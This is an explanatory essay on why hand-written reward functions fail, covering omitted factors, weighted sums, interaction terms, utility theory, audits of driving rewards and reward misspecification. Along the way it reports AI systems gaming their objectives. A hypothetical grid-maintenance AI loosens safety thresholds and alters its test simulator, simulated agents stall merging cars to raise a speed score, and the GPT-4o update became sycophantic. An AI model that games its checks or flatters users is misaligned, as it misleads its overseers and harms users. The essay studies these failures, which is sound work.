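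Leaving out an attribute can still be harmless. The attribute may already be close to the worst value it can take, as when the robot's motor can never be louder than a hum. It may trade off against the listed attributes at a constant rate, with each loss matched by an equal gain. It might not compete with them at all, although the model excludes this case by assumption. For example, if driving gently both saves electricity and keeps the wards quiet, a penalty for electricity also protects the patients' sleep. Training may also stop early enough to avoid harm, as it would if it stopped at the best point in the table.

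The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that everything competes for the same resources. For a real task, a designer would have to ask, for each factor left out, whether the agent could earn more reward by sacrificing it. That question is useful for factors the designer knows about, but nobody can ask it about factors they haven't thought of.

### Limiting impact and updating the reward

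Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a remedy in which the robot can't change anything that its reward doesn't mention. With the missing attributes fixed, any gain in a suitably written proxy is an equal gain in total value, but there may be no gain available. In the website example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves just enough resources to keep revenue and engagement at 1, so the total stays at 16 and never reaches 20.

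Attributes that nobody has identified are also hard to protect. Researchers have tried penalising change in general, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the least change isn't always the best. The robot's boxes may hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, so nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred to the patients, who believe that breaking it would make them less likely to recover. A general penalty on change can't distinguish these cases.

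The other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend including the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the value gained per unit of resources spent on them. At the start of the website example, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 0.07 each for diversity and well-being, so revenue and engagement belong in the proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the total is 20, the highest possible, so the person should stop the system.

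Updating the proxy works only if the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers a missing attribute only when it needs the resources for a listed one. A wasteful robot might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. Even with an efficient robot, updating might not lead to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies does. At each interval, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves the other attributes unchanged.

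The person in the model can see every attribute, knows how much each one matters at that moment, and checks often enough to keep up with the robot. The robot doesn't interfere with updates. Real designers have less information, so updating the reward helps with an unforeseen factor only after somebody notices the damage and finds its cause. If the hospital robot wakes patients, the nurses will hear about it the next morning and the designer can add a penalty for noise. If its wheels carry an infection between wards, people may fall ill weeks later and nobody may suspect the robot.

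Economists also suggest weakening the rewards for factors that are easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about workers with several tasks. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a designer who can't measure considerate driving may do better to reward speed less. The best weight for a listed factor therefore depends partly on which factors were left out.

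### How much information a safe reward needs

Designers can easily correct any single omission once they know about it, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the number of possible failures makes the problem difficult. They imagine an AI that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

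They also prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a fixed reward must contain if a highly capable agent is to maximise it safely:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the agent's highest probability of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the gap between a safe result and the result of maximising an arbitrary reward, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins. If a safe result scores 0.5 and maximising an arbitrary reward scores about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the reward then needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. A typical hand-written reward takes up a few kilobytes.

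The size of this figure depends on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But someone who dislikes a broken vase in one room will also dislike one in the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with equal value, where p becomes the chance of reaching the easiest group. If that chance is one half, the same calculation gives only 4.7 bits. They argue that a whole group may be no easier to reach than a single outcome, but this assumes that an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none. That seems doubtful for a group as broad as "the patients sleep through the night". The theorem is a good argument against listing outcomes one by one, but a much weaker one against rewards that rely on general categories.

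Marklund and colleagues also show that even a reward containing very little information can be useful if the agent optimises it only gently. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The website example, where the best point came halfway through training, is a simple case of this effect. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### A procedure for building the list

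A careful method might produce better lists of factors, even if complete ones are out of reach. Shi and Knox propose a framework for people without expertise in reinforcement learning. It starts with a description of the task in ordinary language and ends with a weighted sum.

The designer begins by listing as many objectives as possible, then asks why each one matters, and why each answer matters in turn. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways to save time. "Drive smoothly" becomes "minimise passenger discomfort". For the hospital robot, "keep the battery charged" matters because it prevents failed deliveries, which matter because samples must reach the laboratory on time. A designer who asked these questions would be unlikely to reward the robot for staying on its charger.

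Next, the designer chooses a measure for each fundamental objective, such as trip duration in seconds for time and a satisfaction score for comfort. If no suitable measure exists, Shi and Knox advise splitting the objective into more concrete parts. If an agent could game one measure, they advise using several, so that the agent can do well on all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wants.

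Choosing how to measure a listed factor can introduce new gaps. In their driving example, collisions are measured by peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Hitting a wall would register strongly, but knocking down a pedestrian at low speed might barely register, because a person weighs so much less than a car. The reward would therefore largely miss one of the worst kinds of collision, even though the designer was right to list avoiding collisions as an objective. It would also penalize hard braking that prevents an accident.

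The list may now be long, with several variables that measure much the same thing. To shorten it, the designer draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects and gives each variable a penalty for being selected. A selection covers a variable if it includes that variable or covers all of its direct causes. The designer wants the selection with the lowest total penalty that covers every important outcome, which means it must block every path from a root cause to one of those outcomes. Standard network-flow algorithms solve this problem exactly and quickly.

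Suppose that counting woken patients takes 10 units of effort because nurses have to report them. In the graph, two factors cause patients to wake, the robot's noise, which takes 3 units to measure, and the hour, which takes 1. Noise in turn depends on speed (1 unit) and the floor surface (4 units). The designer can count woken patients for 10 units, measure noise and the hour for 4, or measure speed, floor surface and the hour for 6. The procedure selects noise and the hour because measuring them takes the least effort.

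That saves 6 units but loses some protection. If the robot's headlamp also wakes patients and nobody drew that arrow, a reward based on the listed causes omits the lamp's effect. A count of woken patients would have included it even if nobody foresaw it. Replacing an outcome with its causes also goes back to rewarding means instead of ends, which the "why" questions were supposed to prevent.

The last step is to set the weights with comparison questions, such as whether one late sample is worse than 32 woken patients. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the next question splits the remaining ones near their centre. If one late sample is equivalent to between 0 and 64 woken patients, six questions can narrow that range to a width of one. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it is not yet known how well people answer these questions or how good the resulting rewards are.

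The procedure should catch several common mistakes, such as treating means as ends, counting outcomes twice, and using weights that nobody has compared with real preferences. It helps less with unforeseen factors, because "why" questions can only start from objectives that somebody has already mentioned. A biologist who never imagined cannibalism wouldn't have listed "avoid cannibalism" as an objective to ask about. The procedure calls for an exhaustive list of objectives, which is impossible according to the first half of the argument.

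Shi and Knox also assume that a weighted sum is good enough, and the hospital example shows how this can go wrong. A count of woken patients automatically includes the interaction between noise and the hour, but a weighted sum of noise and hour loses it unless the designer notices and adds a variable for noise at night. The comparison questions don't reveal the problem, because the procedure chooses each one so that either answer is consistent with all earlier answers. The procedure will therefore produce weights even when the person's preferences don't fit any weighted sum.

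## Combining the factors: when no weighted sum can be right

A designer might list every factor, measure each one perfectly and still find that no weights work. For the delivery robot, this happens with only two factors, its battery charge and its distance from the charger.

Suppose most parcels are waiting about 200 metres from the charger. With 80% charge, the robot is better placed 200 metres out, where the parcels are, than 20 metres from the charger. With 15% the order reverses, because the robot can get home from 20 metres but not from 200. The designer wants a score that ranks these situations correctly. (It could serve as a shaping potential or go straight into the reward.)

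Let f(b) be any score for a charge of b per cent, and g(d) any score for a distance of d metres. If the total is f(b) + g(d), the two orders require:

- With 80% charge: f(80) + g(200) > f(80) + g(20), so g(200) > g(20).
- With 15% charge: f(15) + g(20) > f(15) + g(200), so g(20) > g(200).

These can't both be true. A weighted sum is the special case where f(b) = w₁b and g(d) = w₂d, so no weights give both orders. A separate curve or threshold for each factor fails too, because the proof doesn't depend on the shape of f or g.

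Multiplying two positive scores doesn't help either, because f(80) and f(15) cancel in the same way. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to the mathematics of decisions with several criteria, point out that an additive score and a multiplicative one can express the same ranking. The designer needs a term that depends on charge and distance together.

### A repair, and how it breaks

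The robot needs 0.1% of its charge for each metre of the way home. If the designer wants it to arrive with 5% in reserve, the amount of charge it lacks is

shortfall = max(0, 0.1d + 5 − b)

The "max" sets the shortfall to zero whenever the robot has enough. The score can then be 0.01d minus the shortfall, where 0.01d is the reward for being near the parcels.

| Charge | Distance | Shortfall | Score |
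|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 m | 0 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 200 m | 0 | 2 |
| 15% | 20 m | 0 | 0.2 |
| 15% | 200 m | 10 | −8 |

Both orders are now right. Moving from 20 metres to 200 adds 1.8 points at 80% charge and subtracts 8.2 at 15%. The 10-point difference between these changes measures the interaction, and it would be zero for any sum of separate scores.

The form of the joint term also matters. Designers often model an interaction by multiplying the factors, and d × (b − 50) also ranks these four situations correctly. But at 45% charge it ranks 20 metres above 200, even though a robot 200 metres out could drive home with 25% left. The shortfall works better because it is based on why distance and charge interact.

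If the robot has to bring back a heavy load, its consumption doubles to 0.2% a metre. It then needs 40% charge to get home from 200 metres, so with 35% it will stop 25 metres short. The formula gives 0.1 × 200 + 5 − 35 = −10, so the shortfall is zero and the score is 2, the same as with 80% charge.

A robot that maximises this score will tend to go where the score is wrong. At any given charge, the score is highest at the distance where the robot would get home with exactly the 5% reserve. With 35% charge, that is 300 metres out, where a loaded robot would need 60%. A formula that is only slightly too generous therefore does the most harm at the distance the robot chooses.

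The designer can fix this too, by doubling the 0.1 when the load is heavy. But a cold battery may also hold less charge, a ramp may take more power, and another robot may be using the charger. Each correction is simple, and with two or three factors the whole job is easy. The argument against hand-written trade-offs depends on how quickly the work grows as factors are added.

### When a sum is enough

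Economists and psychologists took up the general question in the early 1960s. The resulting field, multi-attribute utility theory, studies how to assign a number, called a utility, to outcomes that differ in several ways. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is a standard reference.

The most important condition is preferential independence. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) defines a pair of factors as preferentially independent of the rest if a person's preferences between combinations of the two don't depend on the levels at which the other factors are fixed. The trade-off between the two is then the same whatever those levels are.

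The hospital robot's task breaks this condition because the trade-off between delay and sleep depends on the cargo. Waking a patient is worse than delivering office post ten minutes late, but better than delivering an urgent blood sample ten minutes late. If the reward were a sum of separate scores for delay, sleep and cargo, the cargo's score would cancel out of each comparison, leaving the same sort of contradiction as before.

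In the hospital example, delay is always bad and only its importance changes, so a weighted sum will sometimes give delay too much or too little weight. In the battery example, a longer distance is sometimes better and sometimes worse, so a weighted sum will sometimes treat a longer distance as better when it is worse, or the reverse.

When the condition does hold, a sum exists. In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, showed that if at least three factors matter, and every group of factors is preferentially independent of the rest, then under some technical assumptions the preferences fit an additive form:

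u = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

When there are only two factors, a further condition is needed. A weighted sum is stricter than the additive form because each factor's function f must also be a straight line.

Bouyssou and Pirlot describe independence as an almost universally accepted assumption in their field, then give everyday cases where it fails. Most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so the wine can't be scored separately from the food. In another example, someone who eats pizza today may want steak tomorrow, and vice versa.

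That matters for reinforcement learning because the return is a sum of rewards over steps. Waking the same patient three times in one night is probably worse than waking three patients once each. A reward that depends only on the present step gives both cases the same total, unless the robot's description of its situation includes which patients have already been woken that night.

### Chance and the multilinear form

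A reward function must do more than rank outcomes correctly. Training maximises the average return, so the sizes of the rewards must also lead the agent to choose correctly between a safe action and a risky one.

*Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) gives an example in which a person assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. A sum with 2 points for health and 1 for wealth puts these outcomes in the right order, with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. But suppose the person can choose between being only healthy for certain and a coin toss that gives them both or neither. The toss has an average utility of 2.5, so they would take it. Its average score under the sum is only 1.5, compared with 2 for the certain option, so choosing by the sum would mean turning down the toss.

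What the sum lacks is an extra 2 points for having both. With h and w equal to 1 for healthy and wealthy and 0 otherwise, the full formula is

u = 2h + w + 2hw

This is a small case of the multilinear form, which has one curve for each factor and a constant for every product of those curves. The form requires utility independence, which means that a person's preferences between gambles on one factor don't depend on the levels of the others. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971) introduced this condition. Health and wealth satisfy it, since more of each is always better, but the robot's distance doesn't, because whether more or less distance is better depends on the charge.

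An early experiment tried this form on a problem much like the robot's. Yntema and Klem (1965), in *Telling a computer how to evaluate multidimensional situations*, wanted a computer to judge the safety of landing an aircraft as a pilot would. As Keeney recounts, 20 US Air Force pilots considered landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. Each pilot's formula needed three curves and eight constants, eight being the number of ways to combine the best and worst levels of three factors. Yntema and Klem called the method "interpolation between corners" because the formula fills in the values between those eight extremes.

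Each pilot then chose the safer landing in 40 pairs, and Yntema and Klem judged that the formula's choices matched the pilots' satisfactorily. They could partly predict the formula's likely mistakes from how close the two scores were and how strongly the factors conflicted. They suggested handing such decisions back to the pilot, but a robot can't easily refer decisions to a person during millions of training steps.

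People can therefore specify interactions by hand when there are three factors. With ten, the number of corners rises to 1,024.

Keeney describes a shortcut for some cases. If one factor is utility independent of the rest, and every pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest, the utility must be either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form is

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ)

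where each u with a number is a single factor's score from 0 to 1, each k with a number is that factor's scaling constant, and k follows from those constants. Ten factors then need only ten constants, and yet the formula includes interactions of every order. The catch is that a single number, k, governs them all. If k is positive, every pair of factors reinforce each other, and if it is negative, every pair partly replace each other. Preferences like the hospital's, where the cargo affects the importance of delay but not of electricity, don't fit.

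Keeney still recommends the additive and multiplicative forms as the practical choices for four or more factors. He argues that even when the conditions fail somewhat, the formulas may be good approximations, or an analyst can use different formulas in different regions. The shortfall term similarly applies one rule when the robot has enough charge and another when it doesn't.

### Counting the interactions

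A formula that allows for every possible interaction among n factors needs a term for each factor, each pair, each triple and so on, up to one for all n together. That makes 2ⁿ − 1 terms.

| Factors | Weights in a plain sum | Pairs | All possible terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,575 |

If the designer spent one minute on each term, the 190 pairs would take a little over three hours. All 1,048,575 terms would take two years, working day and night. One minute is optimistic, because each term may need its own formula, as the shortfall did, rather than just a number.

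The natural reply is that most of these terms are zero. The price of electricity has nothing to do with whether a patient is asleep. Bacchus and Grove show how to take advantage of this with generalised additive independence, which allows the utility to be a sum over groups of factors:

u = f₁(Z₁) + f₂(Z₂) + … + fₖ(Zₖ)

Each Z is a group, and the groups may overlap. Bacchus and Grove prove that the sum exists exactly when the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities for every combination of levels within each group, even if the groups' results are correlated differently in the two gambles.

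For the hospital robot, one group might be lateness and cargo, another noise and the hour, and a third electricity alone. If each of the five factors has four levels, a complete table of outcomes has 4⁵ = 1,024 entries. The three groups need only 16 + 16 + 4 = 36 entries. If more noise is acceptable when a sample is urgent, the designer can add noise and cargo as an overlapping group, which brings the total to 52.

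They also prove that if a designer can drop each of two interactions from the formula on its own, the designer can drop both at once. This makes the groups easier to find, because the designer can consider pairs one at a time, and ruling out a pair also rules out every larger group that contains it. For ten factors, the designer answers 45 questions instead of 1,023.

The questions are hard to answer, though, because to rule out a pair, the designer has to be confident that the two factors don't interact at any setting of the others. Someone who thinks only about a full battery might assume that distance and load are unrelated. And if three factors interact in all three pairs, the designer can't tell from the pairwise questions whether the formula also needs a term for the three together.

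Bacchus and Grove think that people are fairly good at judging which factors are relevant to which. That is plausible, but they give no figures on how often interactions are absent from real preferences. Their theorem shows how much work a designer saves if most interactions are absent. The enormous number in the table is an upper limit, and the true number could be anywhere below it, but someone still has to notice each interaction that matters.

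### Physics and preferences

The robot's need to recharge comes from physics. Its battery, distance, load and the slope of the corridor interact because they all affect how much charge it will have left when it gets home. Engineers can measure the robot's power consumption, calculate the remaining charge and check the prediction by driving the robot. However many factors the calculation includes, only the result has to go into the reward. Designers can also leave the physics to the learner, as the warehouse and delivery-van studies largely did.

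The hospital's trade-off between late samples and woken patients comes from what people want, but many interactions depend on both preferences and measurable facts. Lateness matters more for a blood sample partly because the sample spoils, which a laboratory can measure. It also matters because blood may have to be taken from the patient a second time, and how bad that is depends on people's preferences. Separating the facts from the preferences leaves people fewer interactions to judge, all of them about outcomes they understand.

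When people compare examples of behaviour, they don't separate what they want from what they expect on their own. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. The second clip has the worse score so far, but most people would probably prefer it because of what happens next. In the paper's experiments, a model that took account of such prospects predicted people's choices better than one that added up only the rewards within each clip. A designer who asks people which of two situations is better will therefore get answers that mix their wants with their expectations.

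### Why crude sums predict so well

Psychologists have found a strong reason to doubt that interactions matter much. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared human judgement with weighted sums that used unoptimised weights. In the simplest version, he put the variables on a common scale, set their signs so that higher values predicted a higher result, and weighted them all equally. The table gives correlations with the true result, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

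| What they predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time. A two-factor sum even worked for judging whether couples were happy. Harford (2026) retells the result in *The surprising power of simple predictions*: 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing the right variables but bad at combining them, and that simple addition makes up for this weakness.

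The ellipse result is the strongest evidence that a weighted sum can be a close approximation even when factors interact. The experimenters set each ellipse's value with the formula ij + kj + ik, where i, j and k stood for its size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term is an interaction, yet an equally weighted sum of the three factors had a correlation of 0.97 with the formula.

Suppose the value is ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k each run from 1 to 5 and all combinations are equally common. Raising any of them always raises the value, and the plain sum i + j + k accounts for about 95% of the variation in value, a correlation of 0.97. But if the scales run from −2 to 2, the correlation between the value and the sum is exactly zero. Raising i then raises the value when j + k is positive and lowers it when j + k is negative.

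Dawes himself says that weighted sums work well when a higher value of each variable predicts a higher result, whatever the other variables are. The hospital robot's delays meet this condition because lateness is always bad, so a weighted sum might predict people's judgements there quite well. The charging robot's intended scores violate it. The table below compares those scores with the closest-fitting weighted sum, which includes a constant.

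| Charge | Distance | Intended score | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 m | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 200 m | 2 | −0.5 |
| 15% | 20 m | 0.2 | −2.3 |
| 15% | 200 m | −8 | −5.5 |

The correlation is 0.76, higher than for any of the real-life predictions in Dawes's table. But the weighted sum is a poor guide to action, because it scores a robot with 80% charge higher near the charger than near the parcels. A robot that maximises the sum therefore has an incentive to stay near the charger.

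### From prediction to optimisation

Even when Dawes's condition holds, a formula that predicts well may be bad to maximise. His examples mostly concern choices from a fixed set of candidates. When the Denver police were choosing new ammunition, for instance, researchers asked ballistics experts to rate bullets for their ability to stop an attacker, the injury they caused and the danger to bystanders, then gave the three ratings equal weight. The chosen bullet was better than the old one on all three. According to Dawes, all but eight of the bullets were clearly inferior to some other bullet, so any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight.

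An agent in training creates its own candidates. Suppose it has nine units to divide among i, j and k, and the true value is again ij + kj + ik. An equal split is worth 27, but an equally weighted sum gives every split the same score. If one weight is even slightly larger than the others, a difference that would hardly affect prediction, an agent maximising the sum will put all nine units into that factor, and the true value will be zero.

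The damage a weighted sum does depends on how far the agent can move the factors. If every factor had to stay between 1 and 5, the worst division of the nine units would still be worth 23. The sum predicts well in that range and does little harm there. It fails badly when the agent can leave that range, and an agent that earns more reward by leaving will usually learn to do so.

*Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2021) provides some experimental evidence from agents that reuse old behaviour when the reward changes. In one simulation, an agent moved through four rooms collecting boxes and triangles, each orange or blue. Each combination of colour and shape had its own random reward, so the value of a colour could depend on the shape. An established method could use only weighted sums, so Reinke and Alameda-Pineda gave it a linear fit to each reward, while their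 own method used the actual rewards.

When the linear fit was nearly exact, the two methods performed about equally well over 300 tasks. Where the fit was worst, agents using the weighted sum earned less than half as much as those using the new method. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the new method also did better in a separate test with exactly linear rewards. Still, the gap widened as the fit got worse, which is what we would expect if the weighted sum were responsible.

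In their second simulation, a car earned rewards for staying at preferred distances from three markers. The reward was a sum of one curve per marker, so it had no interactions. But a straight line can't express a preference for a middle distance, and the agent with the weighted sum did worse than one that used no transferred knowledge. A designer could fix this by giving the agent the curves as factors.

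### Putting the interaction inside a factor

Defenders of weighted sums make the same suggestion for interactions. In *Analysis of Preference Dependencies Among Objectives*, Keeney (1981) advises analysts to find out why the factors depend on each other, then split them or replace them with others that depend on each other less. In the hospital, the designer could replace lateness and cargo with the number of spoiled samples and the hours staff spend waiting. Each new factor might then have a constant weight.

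Dawes gives an example from banking. Loan officers studied the accounts of 60 firms and tried to pick out the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80% correctly. This ratio captures an interaction, because how much an extra million in debt matters depends on how much the firm owns. Since the interaction was already built into the ratio, no further combining was needed.

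Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors blame failures of independence almost entirely on badly structured factors. This position is hard to refute, because whenever a sum fails, its defender can say that the designer chose the wrong factors. In the extreme case, the designer could make the entire reward a single factor with a weight of 1. The defence is useful only when the new factors are easier to define than the original interactions, as spoiled samples are.

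Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, offer some evidence on how well people do this. In their driving simulation, the hand-written reward had four factors: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions. The collision factor was

−exp(−(7x² + 3y²))

where x is the sideways gap between two cars and y the gap along the road. It contains a sensible interaction, because the sideways gap matters a great deal when the cars are level and hardly at all when one is far ahead.

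Fifteen drivers chose between pairs of simulated trajectories. For each driver, Katz and colleagues then added a fifth factor to the hand-written reward, a small neural network trained on that driver's choices. It improved prediction accuracy on new pairs by between 2% and 21% for every driver but one. The network's inputs were the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car, all of which the hand-written factors already reflected in some form. The hand-written reward therefore didn't capture everything these inputs could reveal about the drivers' preferences. Interactions don't necessarily explain the whole improvement. For one driver, the learned factor had a sharp peak when the car was heading straight down the road, so part of the improvement may have come from a better curve for a single factor.

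## Setting the weights

Even when a weighted sum is the right form, designers still have to choose the weights, which act as exchange rates between factors. They can calculate these rates before training, and the results are often surprising.

If every trip ends in either a delivery or a collision, the earlier weights of 10 points for a delivery and −500 for a collision give the average trip a positive score as long as the chance of a collision is below 10/510, or just under 2%, even though the penalty looks severe.

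### Reading the risk off the reward

Knox and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a general test. For a car, it compares the returns of three runs: a drive that goes well until it ends in a crash halfway, a complete drive, and staying parked. The indifference point is the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked earn the same on average:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

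Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

The highest chance of a crash at which driving still pays is 1 − p.

One of their examples is a reward that Isele and colleagues wrote for crossing road junctions. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. If a crossing takes 4 seconds, a complete drive earns 0.8 and a crash halfway earns −10.1. Staying parked until the 20-second time limit earns −1. So

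p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

This reward favours crossing over staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below 16.5%, or about one crossing in six. Knox and colleagues convert this threshold into a distance by multiplying the length of the route by p/(1 − p) + 0.5, where p is the chance of crossing safely and 0.5 counts the half-finished drive that ends in the crash. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so the threshold is one crash every 110 metres.

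The three weights and the time limit together determine the 16.5% figure, which appears nowhere in the reward itself. Most people wouldn't think of the time limit as part of the trade-off. At junctions where the car's view was blocked, the limit was 60 seconds, so staying parked costs 3 points. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the same weights raise the acceptable chance of a crash to 35%, about twice as high. This is the highest risk worth taking if the only alternative is never to cross, but the car can also wait for a gap.

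### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined 10 closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details. They could calculate the returns for nine, but in the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible.

| Problem | Rewards or publications with it |
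|---|---|
| Rewards helpful behaviour, not just outcomes | 13 of 19 |
| Scores a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Doesn't require safer driving than a drunk 16–17-year-old's | 9 of 9 |
| Leaves out at least one of the eight attributes of good driving | 10 of 10 |
| Leaves part of the reward or the task undescribed | 9 of 10 |

The helpful behaviour included overtaking, staying near the centre of the lane and not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

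Most of the seven rewards that favoured the crash did so because points for speed or progress add up over a drive, while the crash penalty applies once. In one of them, a car at the ideal speed earns 5 points every tenth of a second and loses 10 for a collision, so a fifth of a second of driving pays for the crash. Another, published with the driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 point per metre and takes off at most 0.00002 for collision damage. A car that drives half a kilometre and then wrecks itself earns 501 points, compared with 0 for staying parked. (One of the seven was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards.)

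Only the junction reward and one for driving through crowds passed this test. The crowd reward allows about one crash per kilometre, which is the lowest rate of the nine but still about 2,000 times the rate Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. To match that estimate, the junction reward would need a crash penalty of about 180,000 points instead of 10.

These comparisons are rough because they depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and the human figures count only collisions that the police recorded. The cars also drove in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. But no plausible correction would close the 2,000-fold gap, and a researcher could have found that gap with a few minutes of arithmetic.

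The indifference point is one of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues recommend. They look for the following problems:

1. The reward includes points for behaviour that is only a means to an end.
2. One run scores higher than another that people agree is better.
3. The indifference point implies more risk than people would accept.
4. Agents learn to exploit a loophole.
5. An outcome that matters is missing.
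6. Two factors measure the same outcome.
7. The designer tuned the reward by trial and error to improve the agent's performance.
8. The description of the task is incomplete.

Any of the first five is a flaw, while the last three are warnings.

### Why designers keep crash penalties low

A large crash penalty can stop an agent from learning to drive. An untrained agent crashes often, so at its current skill, parking may earn more reward than driving. The agent then stays parked and never gets the practice it needs. Even the junction reward's penalty of 10 makes parking the better choice for an agent that crashes on half its crossings.

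Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or add shaping rewards carefully. They also note that no single lenient penalty works throughout training, because a penalty small enough to let an untrained agent practise is too small for a skilled one. They propose setting the true crash weight at a level that would be acceptable on real roads, starting training with a much smaller weight, and gradually raising it to the true level. This separates what the designer wants from what helps the agent learn. They haven't tested the proposal on a car, and they leave learning from a reward that passes the checks to future research.

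They also suggest choosing the true weights by expressing every factor in money. Some prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which it uses to price small changes in the risk of death. At that rate, a trip with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone should incur a charge of $1.16.

Other factors are harder to weight. Breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time or prison, which have no obvious common unit. A constant weight can also be wrong. Suppose a car earns points in proportion to how much of the route it completes. A car that always stops halfway then scores the same as one that finishes half its trips and cancels the rest, though Knox and colleagues say they would much prefer the second car.

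### Wrong weights and wrong factors

A wrong weight may do less damage than a wrong factor. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, compared the two in simulations of traffic, COVID-19 policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game *Riverraid*. For each, they defined a "true" reward, trained agents on a flawed version and measured how the agents did on the true one. Their nine flawed rewards fell into three classes:

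- **Misweighting:** the right factors with the wrong relative importance.
- **Ontological errors:** different factors standing in for the same goal, such as average speed in place of journey time.
- **Errors of scope:** the right measure applied to too small an area, such as traffic speed on highways but not on local streets.

When Pan and colleagues trained larger neural networks, the true reward fell in only one of the four cases of misweighting, compared with four of the five other cases. This fits Dawes's finding that choosing the variables matters more than weighting them precisely. But nine cases is a small sample, and the result depends on how wrong they made each weight. With the misweighted *Riverraid* reward, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but when they trained an agent for longer, its true score rose at first and then fell.

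In four of the nine cases, the behaviour changed suddenly as the networks grew. One of these involved cars joining a highway, with average speed as the reward. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slightly slowed the traffic. Larger networks stopped them on the ramp indefinitely, which raised the average speed because most of the cars were already on the highway. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen nothing wrong. In most cases the flawed and true rewards were still positively correlated, so checking that they usually agree would not have caught the problem.

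Those experiments used small networks in simulators. Researchers have since tested combined rewards on language models, and the results make weights look less reliable than Pan and colleagues' figures suggest.

### The GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, is a well-known case of combined reward signals going wrong in a released product. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

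OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the finished model. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

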